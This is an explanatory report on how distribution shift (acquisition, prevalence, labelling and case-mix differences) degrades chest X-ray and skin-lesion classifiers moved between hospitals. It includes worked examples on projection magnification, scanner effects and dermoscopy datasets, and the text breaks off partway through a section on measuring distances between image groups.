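# Moving Medical Image Classifiers Between Hospitals: Distribution Shift in Chest X-ray and Skin-Lesion Diagnosis

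## What can change between two hospitals

A medical image classifier is a program that estimates from an image, such as a chest X-ray or a magnified photograph of a mole, whether a patient has a particular disease. Current classifiers are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the output agrees with the diagnoses attached to a large set of example images. The source hospital is the one that supplied those images, and the target hospital is the one that wants to use the classifier. The target may have different machines, patients and diagnostic habits. A classifier that does well at the source can do noticeably worse at the target, even though its scores look just as confident. Researchers look for such drops with an external test, which evaluates the classifier on images from a hospital that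 supplied no training data.

### From image to decision

Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, describe a typical pipeline for chest X-rays. They crop and shrink each image to 224 by 224 pixels, from originals that are often more than 2,000 pixels wide, and rescale the brightness values to one common range. The network converts these pixels into a list of 1,024 numbers, the feature vector h(x), where x stands for the image. For each finding it also holds a matching list of weights, w. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products together with a constant b, and passes the sum through the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

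s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h(x) + b)))

The result is the score for one finding, such as pneumonia. A skin classifier does the same with a dermoscopic image, which is a magnified image of the skin with surface reflection suppressed. It usually has to choose among several diagnoses, so it uses a related function, the softmax, which gives each diagnosis a score and makes the scores add up to 1.

Someone has to pick a threshold τ to turn the classifier's score into a decision. If a case scores above τ, the program calls it positive, and the X-ray moves up the reading list or the mole goes to biopsy. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that the choice of τ is a medical one because it fixes how many false alarms a doctor will accept for each true case. At a threshold of 10%, the doctor accepts up to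 nine. When the classifier moves to the target hospital, its weights stay the same, and τ does too unless someone changes it.

### The public collections

Much of the research on moving classifiers between hospitals uses public image collections, each of which stands in for a hospital or a pair of hospitals. Five are important for chest X-rays. ChestX-ray14 holds 112,120 frontal X-rays from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Bethesda, Maryland. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, used text mining to extract its labels for fourteen findings from radiologists' written reports. CheXpert has 224,316 X-rays from Stanford's hospital in California, US. *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets* (2020) describes its labels as the output of rules applied to the reports, apart from a test set of 500 images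 that eight radiologists labelled by consensus. MIMIC-CXR contains 377,110 images from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, US, and its labels also come from software applied to the reports. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) released it in a form ready for machine learning in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*. PadChest comes from Hospital San Juan in Alicante, Spain. Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019), in *PadChest*, had physicians label 27% of the reports and trained a neural network on those to label the rest. For VinDr-CXR, Nguyen, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *VinDr-CXR*, took 18,000 X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi, Vietnam, and had 17 radiologists label the images directly.

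Labels taken from reports can differ greatly from labels assigned by looking at the image alone. A doctor writing a report can draw on blood tests, symptoms and earlier scans, so the label may record something that isn't visible in the image.

Three collections matter for skin lesions. HAM10000 consists of 10,015 dermoscopic images from the Medical University of Vienna, Austria, and a skin cancer practice in Queensland, Australia. Its diagnoses come from pathology for just over half of the images and from follow-up, expert consensus or a non-invasive form of microscopy for the rest (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018, *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*). BCN20000 has 19,424 images from Hospital Clínic in Barcelona, Spain, linked to diagnoses in a reference database. Most show lesions so hard to diagnose that doctors removed them and sent them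 to pathology (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2019, *BCN20000*). The third collection comes from the Memorial Sloan Kettering (MSK) cancer centre in New York, US. *Mitigating the Influence of Domain Shift in Skin Lesion Classification* (2023) uses both the MSK images and BCN20000 as targets for models trained on HAM10000 images. Researchers get the MSK images from the ISIC archive, a public store of skin images whose diagnoses were made in different ways. Tschandl and colleagues found that pathology had confirmed 26.3% of the archive's diagnoses as of early 2018.

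### Four kinds of difference

Write y for the label of an image: 1 if the disease is present, 0 if not. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the frequency of every combination of image and label at a hospital. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y)

In the split p(y | x) p(x), p(x) is how often each image occurs and p(y | x) is the probability of disease given the image. In the split p(x | y) p(y), p(y) is the prevalence, the share of patients with the disease, and p(x | y) describes what diseased and healthy images look like. A distribution shift is any difference in p(x, y) between source and target. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) proposed this as the standard definition in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, after finding half a dozen competing names in the literature. They also pointed out that in medical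 diagnosis the disease normally causes the symptoms, which makes p(x | y) p(y) the more natural split.

In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) add a third variable, z, for the patient's actual anatomy, which the image measures imperfectly. This makes it easier to distinguish differences in imaging equipment from differences in patients.

Acquisition shift is a difference in how a hospital takes or processes its images. In symbols, p(x | z) changes, so the same body gives a different image. On a chest X-ray, the heart looks larger when the beam passes from front to back (the AP projection) than from back to front (PA). Bustos and colleagues warn that a model with too few AP examples may report an enlarged heart where only the projection differs. The skin images in HAM10000 also differ in how they were taken. The oldest Vienna pictures were film slides,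 which the team scanned and colour-corrected, while the Queensland doctor used digital cameras.

*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), like many machine-learning papers, classifies scanner differences as "covariate shift", in which p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. This assumption is convenient but hard to guarantee. If one scanner blurs small nodules, a clean-looking image from it is weaker evidence that the patient is healthy than the same image from a sharper scanner.

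In prevalence shift, the disease is more or less common, but diseased and healthy images each look the same as before (p(y) changes and p(x | y) does not). Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, compared three US hospital systems and reported pneumonia in 34.2% of X-rays at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in the Indiana University network. In skin-lesion data, melanomas make up 15% of the Queensland images in HAM10000 (342 of 2,259) but 0.6% of the images in a Vienna series (24 of 3,954) that came mostly from monitoring moles over time. Both gaps partly reflect how people selected or labelled the images, so neither is purely prevalence shift.

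Even a pure prevalence shift changes what a given image means. By Bayes' rule,

p(y=1 | x) / p(y=0 | x) = [p(x | y=1) / p(x | y=0)] × [p(y=1) / p(y=0)]

The first factor on the right is the evidence in the image, which stays the same. The second is the odds of disease before anyone looks at the image, about 0.52 at a prevalence of 34.2% and 0.012 at 1.2%. An X-ray that should score 0.50 at the first hospital should therefore score about 0.02 at the second. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) defines prevalence shift with p(y | x) constant, but its method resamples images by label to match a new prevalence, which makes sense only if p(x | y) is constant.

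Labelling shift is a difference in how two hospitals would label the same image. Other groups later had radiologists relabel some of the chest X-rays in the NIH collection. Cohen and colleagues compared the old and new labels using F1, a measure of overlap between two sets of positive cases that reaches 100% when the sets are identical. For pneumonia, F1 was 10% in the worst comparison. In dermatology, the difference is often in how much evidence a diagnosis requires. The Vienna follow-up programme accepted a mole as benign if it had not changed in a year and a half, and pathology confirmed only 1.2% of that series, compared with 100% of the Queensland images. A clinic that removed and tested the same moles might well find a few melanomas.

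Prevalence shift also changes p(y | x), as the calculation above shows, so a difference in p(y | x) is not enough to diagnose labelling shift. *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning* (Ianatchkova, 2026) therefore defines labelling shift as a change in the probability of the assigned label given the patient's true state. This definition distinguishes the two shifts, but it is hard to apply because the true state is usually unobserved. For example, if a radiologist grades images from an unfamiliar scanner more severely, the labelling policy can appear to have changed when it has not.

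Case mix is the make-up of a hospital's patients by age, sex, severity, body site and diagnosis. When it changes, p(z) changes, and usually p(x | y) does too, because the "diseased" label then covers different forms of the disease and the "healthy" label different kinds of people. The Mount Sinai patients were 63 years old on average and the NIH patients 47. Four fifths of the Mount Sinai X-rays with recorded equipment came from portable machines, which staff use for patients who cannot stand. For skin, the Vienna clinic sees referred high-risk patients, often with many moles, while the Queensland practice sees primary-care patients with heavy sun damage. BCN20000 includes lesions on nails and mucosa, which the HAM10000 team excluded. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) uses the term more narrowly, so that a case-mix shift in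 diagnosis means only a change in p(y).

Real moves combine these differences. Mount Sinai and the NIH differ in patient age, equipment, prevalence and labelling method. A rule-based program extracted the NIH labels from radiology reports, while a statistical model trained on 405 hand-labelled reports extracted Mount Sinai's. Nobody can tell from the labels alone how much of the 28-fold gap in pneumonia reflects a difference in disease. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) lists a similar combination of changes for a dermatology model that moved from US clinics to Australia and New Zealand, where technology, demographics, disease prevalence and season all differed. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues called simultaneous changes in both factors of the joint distribution impossible to solve.

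Cohen and colleagues think that for chest X-rays, differences in labels cause most of the drop in performance between hospitals. Their models transferred well for an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs but badly for pneumonia and "infiltration", and they reason that a change in the images alone should not have left performance on half the findings intact. The argument has some force but is not conclusive, because a change of scanner may affect faint findings more than large ones. A model may also have learned a shortcut, an image feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease.

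Adjusting a model's scores for a new prevalence can correct a prevalence shift, but Roschewitz and colleagues warn that the same adjustment can seriously harm the model if the actual problem is a change in the images.

### Measuring performance

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the model calls positive, p(s(x) > τ | y=1). Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it calls negative, p(s(x) ≤ τ | y=0). Each looks at only one group of patients, so neither depends on how large the groups are. A doctor with a flagged X-ray in hand wants a different number, the positive predictive value (PPV, or precision), which is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. With prevalence π,

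PPV = sensitivity × π / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

Suppose two hospitals, one with Mount Sinai's pneumonia prevalence and the other with NIH's, each use a model with a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.90 on 10,000 patients.

| | Prevalence 34.2% | Prevalence 1.2% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with pneumonia | 3,420 | 120 |
| of whom flagged | 3,078 | 108 |
| of whom missed | 342 | 12 |
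| Patients without pneumonia, flagged | 658 | 988 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.82 | 0.10 |

With the same model, about four in five flags are right at the first hospital, while about nine in ten are false alarms at the second. The figure of 0.90 is generous, since the pneumonia models of Zech and colleagues separated the groups less well than that even at their own source hospitals. The example also holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, which is safe only under a pure prevalence shift. If pneumonia is also milder at the second hospital, the model will probably miss more cases.

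Sensitivity and specificity are measured at one threshold, while the AUROC is the area under the curve of sensitivity against 1 − specificity across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. The AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores, not their size. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of an ovarian cancer model whose probabilities are all divided by 100. The AUROC stays the same, but doctors following the model would now advise even the highest-risk women against advanced surgery.

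The AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against sensitivity, and many researchers recommend it for rare diseases. Its chance level equals the prevalence, so it is hard to compare between hospitals where prevalence differs. An AUPRC of 0.30 would be worse than chance at Mount Sinai and about 25 times chance at the NIH. Van Calster and colleagues advise against using it as a summary measure because it also ignores the healthy patients whom the model correctly classifies as healthy.

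A model is well calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so one in ten patients with a score of 0.10 should have the disease. Van Amsterdam points out that sensitivity, specificity and AUROC depend on p(x | y), while calibration depends on p(y | x). A pure prevalence shift should therefore leave AUROC unchanged but worsen calibration. The mathematics is sound, but only 16 of the 1,170 validation studies in van Amsterdam's review data concerned diagnostic models, so the empirical check is weak for them.

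The pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues only partly fits the pattern. On a plot of observed against predicted pneumonia rates, a well-calibrated model gives a line of slope 1. The model trained at Mount Sinai had a slope of 0.047 on NIH images, and the one trained at the NIH had a slope of 10.4 on Mount Sinai images. But AUROC also fell, from 0.802 to 0.717 for the first model and from 0.750 to 0.695 for the second, which a change in prevalence alone would not have caused.

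## Comparing chest X-rays: projection and scanner

Differences in how radiology departments take X-rays can lower a classifier's AUROC at a new hospital. They are the easiest cause to check because the image files record much of how each X-ray was taken, and the check doesn't require running the classifier.

### What to list first

A comparison of two departments should start with the share of AP and PA images at each. It should then cover the share of images taken on portable machines, the manufacturer and model of every machine, how the files were processed and compressed, and any text burned into the images.

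The share of AP images varies widely between collections. Yayan (2026), in *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, counted 44,805 AP images among 112,104 from the NIH collection (40%). According to *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, portable AP images alone make up 60.5% of the frontal X-rays in MIMIC-CXR, which leans towards intensive care and emergency patients. Aslani, Lilaonitkul and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising Chest X-Rays for Image Analysis by Identifying and Removing Confounding Factors*, found that 71% of images were AP in a UK collection of COVID-19 patients from 14 hospital trusts.

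Hospitals store X-rays as DICOM files, which record details of the acquisition alongside the pixels. These details are often untidy. Bustos and colleagues found the projection spread across four free-text fields and missing entirely for 20,367 images, so they used a neural network to predict it. They also separated AP images of upright patients from those of patients lying down, and put small children in a separate class. Posture is worth recording because it also changes the image. Fluid around the lungs collects at the bottom with a curved upper edge when the patient stands, but causes a general haze when the patient lies down.

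Compression matters when the training images came from a public collection. Hryniewska, Szatkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Checklist for Responsible Deep Learning Modeling of Medical Images*, reviewed 25 COVID-19 studies and found that most of the image collections they used held 8-bit JPEG or PNG copies. An 8-bit file distinguishes 256 grey levels, while DICOM allows 16 bits, or 65,536 levels, and JPEG usually also discards fine detail. A model trained on such copies may receive full DICOM files at the target hospital, so the list should include the software that converts between the formats. Some DICOM files also store the grey scale in reverse. Bustos and colleagues excluded these, and a pipeline that overlooks them will give the model images with black and white swapped.

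Radiologists are so used to the text on X-rays that they can easily overlook it. In the UK, X-rays other than standard PA ones carry a label such as "AP", "sitting" or "supine", so a model can read the projection from the label in the corner of the image.

### Why the heart looks larger on an AP image

An X-ray beam spreads out from a small source, so an object casts a larger shadow the further it is from the detector:

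magnification = source-to-detector distance / source-to-object distance

The heart sits towards the front of the chest, so it is closer to the detector on a PA image, where the chest faces the detector, than on an AP image, where the patient's back is against it. Portable machines also tend to be closer to the patient.

Doctors judge heart size by the heart-to-chest ratio, the width of the heart on the image divided by the width of the chest. A ratio above 0.5 on a PA image usually counts as an enlarged heart, or cardiomegaly. For example, a patient whose heart is 13.7 cm wide and whose chest is 28 cm wide has a true ratio of 0.49. The distances below are illustrative.

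| | PA | AP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source to detector | 180 cm | 100 cm |
| Heart to detector | 10 cm | 15 cm |
| Widest part of chest to detector | 12 cm | 12 cm |
| Magnification of heart | 180/170 = 1.06 | 100/85 = 1.18 |
| Magnification of chest | 180/168 = 1.07 | 100/88 = 1.14 |
| Heart on image | 14.5 cm | 16.1 cm |
| Chest on image | 30.0 cm | 31.8 cm |
| Heart-to-chest ratio | 0.48 | 0.51 |

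The same heart is normal on one image and enlarged on the other. The source-to-detector distance cancels when one width is divided by the other, which leaves

ratio on image = true ratio × (source-to-chest distance / source-to-heart distance)

Part of the effect comes from turning the patient round, which gives a factor of 168/165 and a ratio of 0.498, just under the limit, if the source stays at 180 cm. The rest comes from moving the source in to 100 cm. Two hospitals with the same share of AP images can therefore still differ if one takes them from closer up, so the distance belongs on the list wherever the files record it.

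The effect is small, about 5% of the ratio, and at these distances it changes the diagnosis only for patients whose PA ratio is between about 0.48 and 0.50. Real AP images probably differ by more because patients may also breathe in less deeply for them, as Aslani and colleagues note, and the heart takes up more of the chest when the lungs are less full.

This is the mechanism behind the PadChest team's warning about false cardiomegaly. *Semantic Landmark Detection in Chest Radiograph* (2026) tests the heart-to-chest rule directly on automatically drawn organ outlines. The rule scored 0.92 on PA images and 0.80 on AP images. The score of a second method, called "dense", fell much less, from 0.93 on PA images to 0.90 on AP images, so AP images still seem to hold most of the information about heart size.

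### Projection as a sign of illness

Radiographers take AP images mainly of patients who are too ill to stand, so projection predicts disease apart from any effect of geometry. The odds of a finding are its probability divided by the probability of its absence. After adjusting for age and sex, Yayan found that the odds of consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus) were 3.27 times as high on AP images as on PA images. The odds ratios were 1.90 for infiltration, 1.66 for fluid around the lungs (effusion), 1.63 for collapsed lung tissue and 1.19 for cardiomegaly.

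Cardiomegaly comes last, even though magnification should inflate it. A likely reason is that the labels come from radiologists' reports. Bustos and colleagues point out that radiologists identify the projection first and can then allow for it. Yayan attributes the remaining rise in cardiomegaly to magnification, and the rises in the other findings to both posture and sicker patients. The NIH collection records neither posture nor severity, so researchers cannot separate their effects in that dataset; doing so would take AP and PA images of the same patients.

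These odds ratios can be used to estimate roughly how much a model could gain by recognising projection alone. If about 39% of the X-rays without consolidation are AP, an odds ratio of 3.27 implies that about 67% of those with consolidation are. A program that scored every AP image 1 and every PA image 0 would then reach an AUROC of (1 + 0.67 − 0.39)/2 = 0.64 without using any information about the lungs. For cardiomegaly, the same calculation gives about 0.52, almost chance. Learning projection as a shortcut would therefore improve a consolidation model's score much more, but the model would lose that gain in an intensive care unit where every image is AP.

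Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) found the same problem by a different method in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*. They trained a model on the NIH images, then trained a simpler classifier to predict which images the model would get wrong. Among images labelled as having no effusion, the ones this classifier rated hardest were blurrier and darker, and most were AP. AP images made up 38% of all the no-effusion images but 55% of the model's errors on them. The model was wrong on 12.6% of the no-effusion images overall, which implies that it raised a false alarm on about 18% of the AP images and 9% of the PA images.

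A shortcut would explain this, but so would the poorer quality of AP images or the other lung diseases that patients in bed often have. Whatever the cause, the model's false alarm rate depends on the mix of views. If the rate for each view stayed the same in a department where 71% of the effusion-free X-rays were AP, the overall rate would rise from 12.6% to about 15.6%, even with the same model and machines.

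Comparing two hospitals within each view removes this effect. *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification* did so for MIMIC-CXR and a collection from US veterans' hospitals, and found no statistically significant difference in AUROC. That is encouraging, but a test on a rare finding can easily miss a real difference, and performance on one rare label was worse in the veterans' AP images.

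Projection was a widespread problem in COVID-19 research. Hryniewska and colleagues found that public collections often mixed AP and PA images, and that several did not record the view. Since AP images came mostly from severe cases, a model meant to detect COVID-19 could instead learn to recognize whether a patient was in bed.

Aslani and colleagues tried to measure how much mixing projections harms a model, using 18,133 images from 7,629 patients in the UK collection. Their model had an AUROC of 0.72 on the raw data and 0.75 after they removed 1,201 abdominal and side-view images. When they trained and tested separate models for AP and PA images, each reached 0.81. If the mixed model had benefited from confounding by projection, separating the views should have lowered the score. The rise suggests that in this collection the mixture mostly made the task harder, perhaps because one model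 had to handle two kinds of image. All the tests used images from the same collection, so they don't show whether the gain would carry over to another hospital.

### Manufacturer and processing

Differences between machines are harder to predict from first principles, partly because manufacturers don't disclose their image processing. Guo, Lu and colleagues at Duke University measured how these differences affect performance in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024). They used chest X-rays from one large Brazilian hospital, whose public dataset identifies manufacturers only by number. They trained two models to detect an enlarged heart, one on images from manufacturer 3 and the other on images from manufacturer 5, and tested each on images from both manufacturers. The table gives the mean AUROC and standard deviation over ten runs with different random seeds.

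| | Tested on manufacturer 3 | Tested on manufacturer 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on manufacturer 3 | 0.898 ± 0.042 | 0.880 ± 0.030 |
| Trained on manufacturer 5 | 0.801 ± 0.071 | 0.917 ± 0.071 |

Guo and colleagues report that the model trained on manufacturer 5 fell from 0.917 to 0.801 when it moved to manufacturer 3, and the model trained on manufacturer 3 fell from 0.898 to 0.880 when it moved to manufacturer 5. Each drop compares results on two different sets of images, and one set may be harder. Reading down the columns is fairer because it compares the two models on the same images. On images from manufacturer 3, the model trained on manufacturer 5 is 0.097 behind the other model. On images from manufacturer 5, the model trained on manufacturer 3 is 0.037 behind, which could easily be chance given the spread between runs. A model that moves well from one machine to another may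 therefore not move well in the opposite direction.

Using a single hospital strengthens this experiment because the same reporting habits presumably apply to both sets of images, but the patients may still differ. If the hospital uses one make of scanner on the wards and the other for outpatients, projection and illness change along with the manufacturer. Guo and colleagues normalised the pixel values of all images before training, so rescaling brightness is evidently not enough to remove the difference. In their other experiments, the average drop was larger for MRI (0.097) than for X-ray (0.067) and smallest for CT (0.02), where acquisition is more standardised.

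Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, tried to separate the hospital from the machine. They trained a COVID-19 classifier on 300 X-rays from a Fujifilm machine in a hospital in Santander, Spain. They then tested it on four sets of 94 images, one from the same machine and three from a hospital in nearby Torrelavega. Compared with the Santander test images, the AUROC was

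- 0.098 lower on the same Fujifilm model in Torrelavega;
- 0.189 lower on a Carestream machine, which processes images differently;
- 0.335 lower on a General Electric (GE) machine, which left the classifier at chance.

The team attributes the collapse on GE images to the detector's response function, the curve that relates the X-ray dose reaching the detector to the pixel value. This function is logarithmic in the Fujifilm and Carestream machines and linear in the GE machine. The explanation is plausible, but the GE machine also has its own image processing, and the study included only one GE model, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the response function.

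The team's other analysis is more persuasive about the size of the problem. When they grouped the test images by the features the network extracted, the images fell into three clusters, one for each make of machine. Fujifilm images from the two hospitals were mixed together, and images with and without COVID-19 did not separate at all. The result was the same when they cropped the images to their central part to exclude markers at the edges.

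The drop on GE images is about three times the largest drop in the Duke experiment. This may be partly because the study was small. A network trained on 300 images has little chance to learn which features matter, and estimates from 94 test images are imprecise. A hospital shouldn't assume that 0.335 is typical, but it has good reason to treat a detector type missing from the training data as a warning and to test the model separately on that machine.

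### What to do about projection

Any remedy depends on knowing the view, but the DICOM field that records it may be wrong or empty. The shoulder blades are a useful check because they lie outside the lungs on a PA image. *CXReasonAgent* (2026) measures this as the fraction of each shoulder blade's area that overlaps the lung.

The crudest remedy is a gate, a small classifier that rejects unsuitable images before they reach the diagnostic model. *A clinical validation of VinDr-CXR* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2021) describes one that ran at a provincial hospital in Phu Tho, Vietnam. The diagnostic model was trained only on PA images, so the system reported an image as invalid unless the gate gave it a probability above 0.5 of being PA. The gate reached an F1 of 0.980 on 4,192 validation images. But the images it was trained to reject included side views and other body parts, and the description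 does not mention AP images. AP images matter most here and are much harder than side views to tell from PA images, so 0.980 may overstate how well the gate rejects them. A hospital that wants to use such a gate should test it on its own AP images.

A gate also reduces coverage. At the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-CXR, a strict one would reject at least three in five frontal X-rays, often from the sickest patients. It also doesn't protect against other differences. The VinDr abnormality model scored an F1 of 0.831 in the laboratory and 0.653 at Phu Tho with the gate in place.

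With a separate threshold for each view, AP images can still be used. *CARE-X* (Ranjit, Porya and colleagues, 2026) combines a model that handles both images and text with software that measures the heart and chest. The software classifies the heart as enlarged at a ratio of 0.50 or more on a PA image and 0.55 or more on an AP image. The patient in the worked example, with ratios of 0.48 (PA) and 0.51 (AP), would be normal on both. Based on that example's geometry alone, the AP limit should be about 0.52. The 0.55 limit allows for shallow breathing but may miss some mildly enlarged hearts.

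Ranjit and colleagues chose between the limits using either the view the model judged from the image or the true view. Mistakes about the view were the main source of error, and supplying the true view reduced the false alarms from magnified hearts. Separate thresholds therefore depend on accurate view labels, and a hospital should check a sample of these by eye. Separate thresholds also work for a classifier's score, although choosing them requires labelled images from each view.

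Cropping can remove text that influences a model's predictions. Aslani and colleagues mapped which parts of an image most influenced their model, and in some images the strongest signals came from the writing in the corner. They then raised the contrast, blanked out everything except the lungs and cropped the result. AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.88 on AP images and from 0.81 to 0.82 on PA images.

Blanking out did less well in an external test. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, trained models on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on CheXpert. The AUROC was 0.742 with no special preparation, 0.696 with everything but the lungs and a margin around them blanked out, and 0.738 with a rectangular crop around the lungs. Blanking out may remove useful context, and the sharp edge it leaves can itself become a shortcut. The crop looks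 like the safer choice for a model that has to move between hospitals. It should also cut away most corner text, though Sutariya and Petersen did not measure that.

Neural networks can recognise a patient's race from a chest X-ray although radiologists cannot, which raises the worry that diagnostic models use race as a shortcut. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (*Nature Communications*), Lotter (2024) reported that correcting for acquisition parameters reduces underdiagnosis bias, a model's tendency to miss disease more often in some groups of patients. Sutariya and Petersen describe view position as one of the major contributors to race recognition.

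The two findings could be connected through differences in how often each racial group has portable X-rays. If a single threshold misses more disease on one view, it will miss more disease in the group that has more images of that view. Correcting for the view would then narrow the gap without giving the model the patient's race. Projection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Sutariya and Petersen also cite work in which such gaps tended to disappear after adjustment for age, sex and the mix of diseases. A hospital that finds a gap between racial groups should compare the groups within each view before drawing conclusions about the model.

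## Comparing skin images: camera, body site and diagnosis

An X-ray file usually records which machine took the image. Public collections of skin images rarely include comparable information, so anyone comparing two skin clinics has to rely on the images themselves and on what each clinic knows about its patients.

### What to list

Skin images vary with the device used to take them. A dermoscope uses polarised light or a layer of fluid to make structures below the skin's surface visible, while an ordinary photograph shows mostly the surface. Dermoscopes also differ from one another, and Tschandl and colleagues list six devices used for the HAM10000 dataset, some polarised and some not.

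Photographs of the same lesion can differ even within one clinic. Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, tested a classifier that separated melanomas from moles about as well as dermatologists did. Staff at a US veterans' hospital had photographed 79 lesions more than once, at different angles and magnifications. The classifier classified 24 of the 79 differently depending on the photograph.

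Later work compared devices on the same patients. In *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images*, Vollmer, Winkler and colleagues (2025) used 350 lesions that doctors in Heidelberg, Germany, had photographed both through a dermoscope and as ordinary close-ups. They ran a commercial classifier, trained on 129,487 dermoscopic images, on both sets. AUROC fell from 0.866 on the dermoscopic images to 0.780 on the close-ups. The classifier also gave most kinds of lesion lower scores on the close-ups, so at the standard threshold of 0.5 sensitivity fell from 88.2% to 60.5% while specificity rose from 69.0% to 79.4%. The classifier missed 8 of the 106 melanomas on the dermoscopic images and 38 on the close-ups. Lowering the threshold to 0.31 raised sensitivity on the close-ups only to 69.7%.

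This comparison measures acquisition shift unusually cleanly because the lesions are the same. It may understate the shift in patients' own pictures, since professionals took the close-ups (only 39 of them with a phone) and the team cropped them to reduce ink marks and dark corners. Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, describe household lighting and inconsistent framing in photographs that patients submitted. According to *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion 2 Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, phone images also vary in resolution and background.

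Colour is worth checking separately because curators sometimes alter it. An expert corrected HAM10000 images by hand if they were too dark or had a yellow or green tint. Images fed to a classifier straight from a clinic's camera will therefore differ from the training data even if the clinic uses the same dermoscope.

Whether skin images contain rulers, ink marks or dark borders depends on a clinic's habits. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) explains how ink becomes a shortcut. Doctors choose which areas to mark by how the skin looks, so marks appear more often beside malignant lesions, and a model can learn to associate the two. Clinics have different marking habits, so the association may not hold at another clinic. Young and colleagues cite evidence that ink marks lower a classifier's specificity for melanoma.

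About a fifth of the Barcelona images have a dark frame. For an updated description of BCN20000, Hernández-Pérez, Combalia and colleagues (2024) cropped out the frames and retrained six networks. They report an average gain of 2.5% in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each diagnosis. Their listed scores give a gain of only about 1.3 percentage points, which is less than the usual spread between their repeated runs. All the test images came from the same hospital, so the experiment can't show whether cropping helps a model moved to another hospital.

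The rest of the list describes the patients: their ages, where their lesions are, and their diagnoses.

### Grouping images by clinic, age and body site

Fogelberg, Chamarthi and colleagues (2023), in *Domain shifts in dermoscopic skin cancer datasets*, tried to measure how much some of these differences change the images. They first compared the brightness, contrast, saturation, hue and blur of 450 melanomas and 450 moles from each of three collections: HAM10000, BCN20000 and the MSK images. These properties differed clearly between collections. The team had not expected them to differ so little between melanomas and moles.

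They then discarded all other diagnoses and split each collection by age and body site. Their default group consists of patients over 30 with a lesion on the trunk, arms or legs, which they regard as the typical case. The table gives each group's number of melanomas, number of images and melanoma share.

| | HAM | BCN | MSK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | 465 of 4,699 (10%) | 1,918 of 4,639 (41%) | 565 of 1,847 (31%) |
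| Aged 30 and under | 25 of 557 (4%) | 71 of 879 (8%) | 37 of 464 (8%) |
| Over 30, head and neck | 99 of 220 (45%) | 612 of 932 (66%) | 175 of 292 (60%) |
| Over 30, palms and soles | 15 of 218 (7%) | 192 of 297 (65%) | dropped |

The team dropped any group of 200 images or fewer, which also removed lesions of the mouth and genitals. The study's flow chart includes all body sites in the groups of young patients, but its table lists only the body for them, so these groups are worth checking before reuse.

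The melanoma shares reflect how each collection was assembled more than how common melanoma is. Hernández-Pérez and colleagues explain that the Barcelona hospital treats high-risk melanoma patients and receives difficult cases from other centres.

Lesions look different on different parts of the body because the skin itself differs. Palms and soles have thick, hairless skin with parallel ridges and furrows. The pigment of a benign mole there tends to follow the furrows, while that of a melanoma tends to follow the ridges. On the rest of the body, pigment often forms a fine net, so a classifier trained mostly on trunks and limbs has learned patterns that are of little use on a sole. In *Acral melanoma detection using a convolutional neural network for dermoscopy images*, dermatologists at two South Korean hospitals sorted benign moles on palms and soles into nine types and melanomas into three.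 The HAM group for palms and soles has 15 melanoma images, too few to cover this variety.

Age matters for a similar reason. Doctors look for melanoma with the ABCDE rule, which stands for asymmetry, an irregular border, several colours, a large diameter and evolution over time. Fogelberg and colleagues note that the rule doesn't work for children because their melanomas are often small, evenly coloured, and pink or red rather than brown. The three collections had too few children under 15 to form a separate group, and minors made up only about 15% of the young groups.

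### Measuring the distance between groups

Fogelberg and colleagues measured distance in two ways. For the first, a network that had learned to recognise everyday objects turned each image into a feature vector. The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where |a| is the length of a. It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

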